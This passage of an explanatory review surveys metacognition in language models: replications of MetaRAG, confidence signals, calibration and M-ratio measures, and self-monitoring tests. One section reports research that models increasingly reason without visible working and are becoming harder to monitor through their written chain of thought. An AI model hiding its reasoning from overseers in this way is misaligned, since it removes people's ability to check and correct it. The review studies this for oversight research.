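| Ordinary retrieval | 24.6 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| FLARE | 29.2 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Reflexion | 30.0 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| MetaRAG | 37.8 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 33.4 |

MetaRAG's lead over Reflexion fell from 7.8 to 3.4 points on HotpotQA and from 11.0 to 2.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. FLARE, which searches again when the probabilities of the model's own words indicate uncertainty, came closest to MetaRAG on HotpotQA, with three fewer correct answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored slightly higher than MetaRAG on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. FLARE has no separate evaluating or planning stage, but its reliance on the model's own uncertainty is closer to self-monitoring than MetaRAG's approach.

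Several differences between the studies could explain the lower scores. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5, and Zhou and colleagues had not released their prompts for the rival methods or the list of questions they used. The two studies also used different versions of the expert model. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková found that the MetaRAG code included a reranker, a program that puts the most relevant passages first, which the 2024 paper did not mention. A reranker can improve scores more than the loop does. The best one they tried raised MetaRAG's HotpotQA score from 34.2% to 40.1%, a bigger gain than MetaRAG's 3.4-point lead over ordinary retrieval. They wrote to the original team three times about such discrepancies and received no reply.

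The best threshold also changed. In the replication, MetaRAG scored 33.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA at k = 0.4 and 38.1% at k = 0.2, so it did better when it evaluated less. The monitor seems to have triggered evaluation much more often than in the 2024 study. At k = 0.2, it triggered an average of 1.5 evaluations per question. In the 2024 study, only about 15% of questions reached evaluation at that setting, so the average could not have exceeded 0.75 even with five rounds each. A threshold that depends this much on the models is hard to treat as a general rule for when to think again. Both teams compared thresholds on the questions they used for testing, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

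Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková then looked at the two knowledge checks. The language model judged that it could answer only 1.2% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions from its own knowledge, yet GPT-3.5 got 25.6% exactly right when given no documents. Some of these must have been lucky guesses, since questions like the one about the two films have only two possible answers, but the model still appears to have badly underestimated how many it could answer. On HotpotQA the figures were closer, at 20.4% and 26.4%.

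This matters for the design because the remedies for faulty reasoning and misleading passages apply only when the model reports that it has enough knowledge. If it almost never does, only two of the four rows in the table remain in use, which are to search again or to rely on the passages. This also casts doubt on Zhou and colleagues' explanation that MetaRAG gained more on 2WikiMultihopQA because that collection contained more conflicts between the passages and what the model already knew.

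The check of the passages seems to have had the opposite fault. Zhou and colleagues' formula tests whether the passages support the question, which is odd because a text can support a statement but not a question. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková say the check tests whether the passages support the model's answer. It approved 72.9% of the answers to 2WikiMultihopQA questions that needed retrieval, although MetaRAG's exact match on the collection was 33.4%. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková take this to mean that the evidence was often present but the model failed to connect it. Another explanation is that the check approved many wrong answers. Exact match also rejects correct answers with different wording, so these figures don't establish which explanation is better.

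MetaRAG was expensive too. It called the language model about 15 times per HotpotQA question, and the 500 questions cost $37.66, compared with $1.30 for ordinary retrieval. It answered 17 more questions correctly, at an extra cost of about two dollars each.

### Later systems

Researchers still use MetaRAG as a point of comparison, as in *CIRAG* (2026) and *MEGRAG*. Other systems keep a loop but change how it monitors the work.

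In *Knowing You Don't Know*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced the three stages with a single trained critic in a system called SIM-RAG. They had the system search and answer several times on questions with known answers, and labelled each attempt as right or wrong. They trained the critic, a small model, on these labels to decide whether to accept an answer or search again. Unlike MetaRAG's expert model, this critic learns from the attempts of the system it will supervise. When they had GPT-4 judge its own answers instead, it did about as well on simple questions but considerably worse on multi-hop ones. They suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many of its own wrong answers.

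On 500 HotpotQA questions, SIM-RAG scored about 30% with a small critic and 47.2% with a critic that could see the reference answers. The same model answered the questions in both cases. The difference of about 17 points is an estimate of how much a perfect monitor would improve the score. It also shows how much Reflexion may have gained in its original test, where the feedback came from the reference answers.

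A trained critic can be fragile, though. In the 2026 replication by Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková, SIM-RAG with GPT-3.5 beat MetaRAG on HotpotQA by 42.2% to 34.2% but lost on 2WikiMultihopQA. With Llama 3.3 as the main model, adding a reranker lowered SIM-RAG's HotpotQA score from 43.1% to 18.7% and raised MetaRAG's from 41.5% to 46.7%. Reordering the passages may have been enough to make them unlike the critic's training data.

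Yuan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-cognitive Exploration*, adapted the loop to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items. In their example, a patient has chest pain and indigestion that get worse when the patient lies down. A program that always follows the strongest link may go from chest pain to angina to coronary artery disease and never consider the indigestion. Yuan and colleagues object that MetaRAG could only start a new search at this point, without working out where the first one went wrong. Their system, MetaKGRAG, checks whether its path covers each part of the question, looks for items that took it in the wrong direction, and restarts from a suitable point on the path.

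On a Chinese pharmacists' exam, a small model scored 86.0% with the whole cycle and 78.5% without it. The check for missing parts of the question contributed most, which fits the importance of the passage check in MetaRAG. But an incomplete monitor can be worse than none. On a legal exam, the system scored 71.6% with only that check removed and 73.8% with no cycle at all.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, came closer to self-monitoring. They worked with search agents, which are language models that look things up over many steps. Their fast monitor measures how uncertain the agent is about its next words (reasoning entropy, RE) and how much the retrieved documents differ in meaning (searching entropy, SE). From past successes it learns how much uncertainty to expect for a given spread of evidence:

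expected RE = a × SE + b

It raises an alarm when the agent's actual uncertainty is more than two standard deviations from this value. High uncertainty triggers the alarm when the agent's documents agree, as does low uncertainty when they conflict. Uncertainty alone is not a fault, because it is reasonable when the evidence is mixed. A slower critic examines the step only after an alarm, using notes on similar successes and failures.

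On 100 difficult search questions, this raised one agent's accuracy from 51% to 62%, compared with 55% for a critic that had neither the notes nor the comparison of uncertainties. It added 4% to the running time, while the plain critic added 12%. Without the notes on past experience, accuracy fell to 53%. When the fast monitor used only the agent's own uncertainty and not the documents, accuracy was 57%, so the agent's uncertainty was more useful when combined with information about the evidence. Sun and colleagues also tested an agent built on the same model as the critic, and its accuracy rose from 5% to 29%. Even then, the monitoring relied on notes written by a stronger model, GPT-5.2.

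## Monitoring: judging difficulty before answering and success afterwards

MetaRAG's monitor used a second model to judge answers that GPT-3.5 had already written. Other systems judge different things at different times, and some use signals from the model doing the task. A description of a system's monitoring must therefore include what it judges, when, and what information it uses.

Before answering, a system can estimate how hard a question is or how likely it is to know the answer. These estimates resemble the ease-of-learning judgements and feelings of knowing in Nelson and Narens's scheme. While working, it can check whether its reasoning is going well, and afterwards it can rate its confidence in the result. Early judgements are more useful for control because the system can still choose a strategy or decide how much effort to make, but later ones are based on more evidence.

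A question's difficulty differs from a given model's chance of answering it correctly. A teacher can tell that an exam question is hard without knowing which students will get it right. Similarly, a program can rate difficulty from a question's wording, but it needs information about a particular model to predict whether that model will answer correctly.

### Four sources of information

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. The model can state a probability along with its answer, or it can rate an answer it is given. Any chatbot can do both, but small models' replies provide very little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are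 right.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two ways a model might produce these confidence figures. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might assess the answer automatically while writing it and retrieve that assessment later. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites experiments that support the second explanation.

Another source is the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which FLARE used to decide when to search again. The model computes these numbers anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but most companies do not reveal them to users. They also depend on wording, since a model may be sure of a fact and unsure how to phrase it. One way to address this problem is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and measure how widely the answers are spread across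 the groups. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this method detected false statements better than raw token probabilities did.

Stated confidence and token probabilities may measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The part of stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain predicted this decision, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. A stated confidence of 90% may therefore be closer to a measure of the model's readiness to answer than of its chance of being right.

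Engineers can also read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They train a probe on questions with known answers to learn which patterns tend to precede a correct answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after each question and before the first word of the reply. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on other collections of factual questions better than the models' own stated predictions did, but they did much worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that estimates a model's chance of being right at any point in its reasoning, without making the model write anything extra.

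The fourth source is an outside model, such as MetaRAG's expert model or SIM-RAG's trained critic. It may need only the question and the main model's output.

| Source | What the engineer needs | Main cost | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own words | A prompt | A little extra text, or another call to the model | Before the answer |
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Almost none, unless the program samples several answers | As the answer begins |
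| Activations | Access to the inside of the network | Questions with known answers, and training for the probe | Once the model has read the question |
| Outside model | Another model | Running it, and sometimes training it | Before the answer |

Researchers have not settled how these sources rank by accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that, even for identical answers, the comparison method can change whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better.

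### Which of these is self-monitoring?

When an outside model does the judging, as in MetaRAG, one could say that the pipeline as a whole monitors itself, but the main model does not. Token probabilities and activations come from the main model, but usually another program reads them and decides what to do. Stated confidence seems a better candidate for self-monitoring because the main model also makes the judgement. But the model may only be recognising that a question looks hard, as any reader could.

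*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests whether simple programs that use only surface features of the text can predict a model's success as well as the model itself can. The researchers had each model judge 20 times whether it would answer a question correctly, and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. On three of the six question collections, the programs matched or beat the model's own judgement. Stated confidence can therefore be useful without involving much self-knowledge.

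The same doubt applies to activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run text through the same layers several times. A probe could use activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the final answer would be right. But once the researchers accounted for each question's difficulty, early activations added little to predictions across different questions.

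*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides better support for the prefix "self". In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities. Both measures therefore seem to capture only part of a richer internal signal. The model's decisions about whether to answer depended on its internal confidence, so it used the signal without a probe or another program to act on it. That comes close to monitoring and control within one system. However, the activations predicted correctness only modestly, so this does not mean that the model had special access to the truth.

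### Why judge before answering?

Oh and Gobet contrast Monitor-Generate-Verify, which relies on judgements made before the model starts, with "Generate-Verify" methods, in which a model answers at once and checks the result afterwards. Their main evidence that answering at once causes problems is the "prefix dominance trap", in which a poor opening spoils the rest of a model's reasoning.

Luo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, named the trap based on an experiment with 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. They had several reasoning models attempt each problem 32 times. For each model, they picked ten wrong attempts on problems that it sometimes got right and kept the first 15% of each attempt. They then had the model continue each opening 16 times. Its accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when it started from scratch.

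Oh and Gobet take this to mean that later checking rarely corrects a bad start. But Luo and colleagues then showed that an attempt with a bad start can still improve with information from other attempts. They ran several attempts in parallel and shared short summaries between them during the process. For one model with 14 billion parameters, this cut the loss from 19.9 points to 7.8.

Luo and colleagues did not test whether judging a problem first leads to better openings, though it might if the judgement is good. But if a system misjudges the problem and picks the wrong strategy, it will start with a bad opening, and early monitoring would then do harm because of the trap.

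### From Flavell's theory to a program

Oh and Gobet wrote Flavell's theory as a loop. First the system retrieves what it knows about itself, the task and possible strategies, and forms an experience of difficulty:

difficulty = feel(task, earlier outcomes) ⊕ assess(task, knowledge)

The symbol ⊕ means that the two parts combine. The first is an immediate sense that the task is hard, and the second is a judgement based on stored knowledge. The system then selects a strategy, carries it out and evaluates the outcome. If the answer's validity is in doubt, it checks plausibility, and if something seems to be missing, it checks coherence. It then updates its knowledge and either stops or starts another cycle.

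Their version of Nelson and Narens's theory, which deals with memory search, splits the feeling of knowing into two running counts, one of evidence that the answer is in memory and one of evidence that it is not. When there is little evidence either way, the system examines the cues in the question more closely. It continues searching if the positive count is higher and stops if the negative count is higher. Such a system could distinguish having little evidence about whether it knows something from having good evidence that it doesn't.

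Neither algorithm specifies how a machine would produce these feelings. When Oh turned the Flavell version into a working program, the answer was to ask the model for a number. The program runs up to three cycles, each with these steps:

1. **Monitor.** The prompt tells the model to analyse the problem without solving it. The model lists two or three mathematical concepts it will need and rates the difficulty, d, from 0 to 1.
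2. **Choose a strategy.** The model picks one from a fixed list.
3. **Solve.** The model works through the problem step by step using that strategy. The difficulty rating sets two limits: tokens = 400 + 400 × d, and temperature = 0.3 + 0.2 × d. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words.
4. **Verify.** The model scores its solution from 0 to 1 on coherence (the steps connect), plausibility (the approach is reasonable), consistency (the calculations are correct) and goal-conduciveness (it answers the question). It also writes two or three sentences explaining the scores.
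5. **Stop or repeat.** If the four scores average at least 0.85, the program stops. Otherwise it starts another cycle. It returns the answer with the highest average.

In a new cycle, the monitor receives the previous scores and an instruction to raise the difficulty rating if those scores were low. Oh compares this to a person's sense that "this is harder than I thought". When the model solves the problem again, it also receives its previous working and comments.

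The program is simpler than the theory. It runs the same four checks for every kind of doubt, and it doesn't update its knowledge from one problem to the next. The "strategies" are mostly names of operations, such as "multiplication" and "subtraction and division". The prompt for choosing a strategy doesn't include the one that just failed, so the model can pick it again.

### One problem in two cycles

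Suppose the problem is: "Mara buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils. She gives away a quarter of the pencils and sells the rest for $0.50 each. How much money does she take?" (The problem and the model's ratings are invented.)

| Step | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Token limit | 400 + 400 × 0.3 = 520 | 400 + 400 × 0.5 = 600 |
| Temperature | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 | 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
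| Strategy | Multiplication | Multiplication and subtraction |
| Working | 48 × $0.50 | (48 − 12) × $0.50 |
| Answer | $24 | $18 |
| Coherence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plausibility | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Consistency | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Goal-conduciveness | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Decision | Repeat | Stop |

After the first cycle, the model writes that the solution ignores the pencils Mara gave away. In the second cycle it rates the problem as harder, picks a better strategy and gets the right answer.

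The new difficulty rating contributes very little here. It allows 80 more tokens for a problem that takes a few lines, and makes the wording slightly more random. The change of strategy and the comment about the missing pencils are more likely to have fixed the mistake.

The stopping rule is also fragile. If the model had given the first solution 0.8 for goal-conduciveness, the average would have been exactly 0.85 and the program would have returned $24. A solution with perfect scores for everything else could pass with only 0.4 for consistency, even though that score is supposed to show whether the calculations are correct.

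### The test on school arithmetic

Oh's trial used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and 659 arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection. The two Generate-Verify methods it was compared with ran on the same model.

In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. Oh's version stopped when the criticism was positive or after three cycles. Self-Verification, from Weng and colleagues in 2022, checks answers by working backwards. Oh had the model write three solutions to each problem. To check an answer of $18 to the pencil problem, the method would replace one of the original numbers with X, giving the question "Mara bought X boxes and took $18. What is X?" The model should get 4, which matches the original. Starting from $24, it would get 5⅓, so $24 would lose a point. The method picks the answer that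 recovers the most hidden numbers.

| Method | Correct | Accuracy | Average time | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 442 | 67.07% | 7.52 seconds | 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 451 | 68.44% | 6.98 seconds | 2.0 |
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | 497 | 75.42% | 9.60 seconds | 1.3 |

Oh's program solved 46 more problems than Self-Refine and 55 more than Self-Verification. It took 38% longer than Self-Refine and 28% longer than Self-Verification, mostly because of the steps before the solution. Oh ran the test only once, but a gap of 46 problems out of 659 is larger than chance would usually produce between two equally good methods. The program's token limit was never higher than the 800 tokens each of the other two methods had for a solution, so longer working in a single attempt probably doesn't explain the gain either.

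About 70% of the problems needed only one cycle. Oh tentatively takes this as a sign that judging first improves first attempts and helps the model avoid the prefix dominance trap. But the number of cycles depends on the scores the model gives itself, so a model that scores itself too generously would also finish quickly. That is a real possibility with an 8-billion-parameter model, because models of this size often report near-maximum confidence. The methods also count attempts differently, with Self-Verification averaging 1.2 attempts even though it writes three solutions to every problem.

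The experiment tested one model on one kind of problem, using a borrowed list of strategies. Mathematics is also the subject in which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found success hardest to predict in advance. Oh did not test the program with the difficulty rating removed or fixed at 0.5, which would have shown whether the rating mattered.

There was also no plain baseline, in which the model works through each problem step by step and answers. Meta's published result suggests that such a baseline might have beaten all three methods. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a Meta employee gives the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as 84.5%. When one user thought this figure belonged to the older Llama 3 8B, the employee replied that the instruction-trained version of that model had scored 80.6%, which is also above 75.42%. Another result cited in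 the discussion is 76.95%, and a participant suggests that the prompts account for the difference from Meta's figure.

On Oh's 659 problems, a score of 84.5% would be about 557 correct answers, 60 more than Monitor-Generate-Verify got, and even 76.95% would be ten more. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different prompts and Oh used only a sample of the test problems. Still, Self-Refine and Self-Verification may have made the model less accurate than it was without them, and judging difficulty first may only have avoided some of that loss.

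### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Both the difficulty rating and the four scores are text that the model writes about itself, and they may not describe what happened inside the network. Oh acknowledges this and cites a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. That model could accurately report intermediate steps in its reasoning, but its explanation of how it had done a simple addition described a process it had not used.

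The gap matters more as models write down less of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the institute's figures, given by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models the institute had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take up to about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside estimate based on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had previously predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

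Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at this kind of reasoning, and some changes to the network's design also improved it.

This casts little doubt on Oh's results, because Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, but it would affect the same program running on a newer model. The first prompt tells the model to analyse the problem without solving it, but the text can't show whether the model has already solved it. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning could easily solve a school problem before it writes the difficulty rating. It would then be judging an answer it already had, even though the rating came first in the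 text. The token limit would also control less of the model's effort, since it restricts only what the model writes.

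## How accurate models' self-monitoring is when measured as in people

A monitoring stage such as Oh's difficulty rating helps only to the extent that its signal is accurate. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, a program gains nothing by acting on that confidence. Psychologists have developed measures of how well people's confidence tracks their performance, and researchers now use several of them on language models.

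### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A states 80% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% confidence in the other 20, of which 4 are right.

Both models are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence always matches the share of correct answers. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

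ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

The ECE is 0 for both models, but their sensitivity is very different. A common measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every pair of A's answers is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. B has high confidence in 95% of its right answers and low confidence in 80% of its wrong ones:

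AUROC = 0.95 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.875

Only B can use its confidence to decide when to abstain, because A's confidence gives no reason to skip one question rather than another. If B answers only when it is 95% confident, it answers 80 questions and gets 76 right.

Now suppose B said 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 20%. Its AUROC would still be 0.875, but it would be badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 17 percentage points. A program could learn to correct this by converting B's 90% to 20%, but no such conversion could help A.

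*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) illustrates both measures with GPT-3.5, the model that MetaRAG used. GPT-3.5's AUROC on multiple-choice questions was 0.778, and its confidence was higher than its accuracy.

### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task itself. The easier a question is for a model, the more evidence the model has for both its answer and its confidence. A low AUROC can therefore mean poor self-monitoring or just a hard task.

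Psychologists deal with this by first measuring performance on a two-choice task. Suppose a model has to decide whether phrases are positive or negative. It calls 84% of the positive phrases positive (its hit rate) and makes the same call for 16% of the negative ones (its false-alarm rate). The measure d′ is the distance between these rates on a bell curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1 − (−1) = 2

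The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. Researchers then use the confidence ratings to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce equally informative ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the ratings don't reflect all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives after the answer, as when a student remembers something just after writing.

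*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 trials for each model and task, the M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, which means that in every case the ratings reflected much of the available evidence but not all of it.

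Using AUROC instead of the M-ratio would have given different results. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC rose and fell almost in step with d′. GPT-5's AUROC changed from task to task while its M-ratio stayed about the same. DeepSeek judging phrases had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio. AUROC is more useful to someone deciding which answers to trust, whatever makes it high or low, but the M-ratio is a better measure of how well a model monitors itself.

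The M-ratio requires a choice between two options, but most questions that people ask chatbots are open-ended. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, originally reported M-ratios for open-ended trivia questions and later dropped them as invalid. Without two options, d′ can only be calculated from the same table of confidence and correctness as meta-d′, so the ratio is close to 1 however well the model monitors itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) avoids the problem by asking a model whether it knows an answer and comparing how often it replies "yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong.

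Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

share removed = information that confidence gives about correctness ÷ total uncertainty about correctness

In the example above, this is 0 for model A and about 0.48 for model B. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released by 2024, the figure on trivia questions was between 0.15 and 0.30, and their AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.85. The confidence signal was the average probability of the answer's tokens. For all four models, it was least informative on questions about science and technology.

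Every measure in this section depends on knowing which answers were right, so a scoring error can look like a finding about metacognition, as it did in this study. Its first two versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence indicated whether its answers were right. Cacioli withdrew this claim in July 2026 because the scoring program had failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. Of the answers people judged correct, it had missed 53% for one model and 26% for another.

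### Rating scales and token probabilities

When researchers ask a model to rate its confidence as a number, the scale they offer affects the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer general-knowledge, arithmetic and trick questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of questions but got only 79% of those right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it got 85% of the questions with that rating right.

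Other scales changed how informative the ratings were. The table shows M-ratios for four of the models.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

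The 0–20 scale did best for every model. Six levels seem too few to express the differences, while longer scales give the models more chances to default to certain round numbers. On the 60–100 scale, the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 3 and 38, up to 21% of a model's answers fell clearly outside that range.

These M-ratios are not comparable with Servajean and Servajean's, because Dai and Wang calculated d′ from right and wrong answers, a practice Cacioli rejected. Meta-d′ alone was also highest on the 0–20 scale, so the scale's advantage doesn't come only from dividing by d′. But the advantage is small for the best model, and an engineer should test it on the questions that matter before relying on it.

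Researchers still disagree about whether token probabilities are a better signal than such ratings. Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently favour token probabilities, but *Asking Is Not Enough* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that the result depends on which version of the answer researchers score and how they read its probability.

A model's stated confidence can also be combined with the probabilities it gave to each possible number. A model that writes "90" may have given almost as much probability to "70". Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, averaged the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a finer scale without running the model again. This improved their main measure by 2.3 points over the stated number alone. The measure averages a model's accuracy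 as it declines to answer more and more of the questions it is least sure about.

### A battery based on Nelson and Narens

Ratings show what a model reports, while Nelson and Narens were also interested in what a person does with a judgement. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, built a test around their two levels. It has 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In one item, a model has to say whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After answering, it decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that it is right. The main measure is the withdrawal gap:

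withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws all or none of its answers has a gap of 0. Cacioli tested 20 models that were available in spring 2026. Five, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers whether or not they were right. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although most were correct. Eight models were selective, with average gaps of at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 39.4 points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 31.6. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 27.9. The remaining six models fitted none of these patterns on average.

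Cacioli describes the five confident models as consistent with monitoring without control, like Nelson and Narens's spy. But a model that detects its errors and ignores them would behave exactly like one that never detects them, so the test can't show that these models monitor anything.

Some of the most striking results depend on very few mistakes. Sonnet 4.6's gap was 8.3 points on the learning items and 93.0 on the items for executive functions (such as switching between tasks). Judging by its accuracy, it got only two of those 88 items wrong. Withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones would produce that gap. Without those items, its average gap would be about 26 points. GLM-5's gap of 59.1 points in social reasoning likewise seems to depend on five wrong answers. Cacioli gave each model each item only once, so another run could rank the models differently.

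The claim that accuracy and self-monitoring are "largely inverted" is weaker still. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and withdrawal gap was slightly positive, at 0.16, although GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for its gap, and Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for its gap. The battery paper also cites the trivia study as independent support for the inversion, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that result.

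Self-monitoring also did not improve reliably with model size. On the items designed to test calibration, the gap grew from the smallest to the largest GPT-5.4 model, shrank across three Qwen models and hardly changed across three Gemma models.

On the battery's six trick questions about invented objects, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept them all and bet on them all. The models may share a blind spot. With so few questions, the intended answers may also have been less obvious than the scoring implied.

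### Tests adapted from animal research

Psychologists sometimes test animals by letting a monkey skip difficult trials and seeing which ones it skips. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach because language models are trained on so many descriptions of self-doubt that they can produce convincing ones that aren't based on anything internal. It tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

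In the Delegate Game, a model first sees a record of questions that it and a simulated teammate have answered, including how often the teammate was right. For each new question, it can answer or let the teammate answer. The team aims to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should give the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong itself. Ackerman had already recorded how each model did on the same questions outside the game.

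A model could play quite well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore removed the effect of visible cues, such as a question's length and topic, and, where possible, of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but only weakly. The highest remaining correlation was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in their choices.

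Ackerman also compared each model's choices with how it had spread its probability over the possible answers. This tests whether a model uses its internal signal, even if that signal is a poor predictor of whether its answer is correct. The highest correlation was nearly 0.5. The visible cues often predicted the choices as well as or better than this internal uncertainty did, and models misused some of those cues. For instance, several models were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, although they answered those questions more accurately than average.

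The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question the model has already answered, but leaves out that answer, says it was wrong and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said. Answers can also change by chance, so Ackerman ran a version in which the prompt said only that the earlier response had been lost.

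Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best they achieved about half of the possible improvement. Some might have succeeded by adding randomness to their choices or by picking an option they thought unlikely. Ackerman could rule out these explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. These three were not the best models at the Delegate Game, which suggests that judging one's chances and predicting one's answer are separate skills.

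Newer models generally did better at both games, so the low scores may not apply to models released in 2026. But the improvement could come partly from training that makes models more likely to delegate or change their answers.

### Reporting and controlling activations

Ackerman had to infer an internal signal from behaviour. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured activations directly, using a method based on neurofeedback. In a neurofeedback experiment, a person might look at pictures of spiders while trying to lower a fear score computed from their brain activity and shown on a screen.

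For the machine version, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. They measured each model's activations along one direction, combining many of the network's internal numbers into a single score. They turned the score into a label of 0 or 1 and showed the model a series of labelled sentences. The model then had to label a new sentence without being told what the labels meant.

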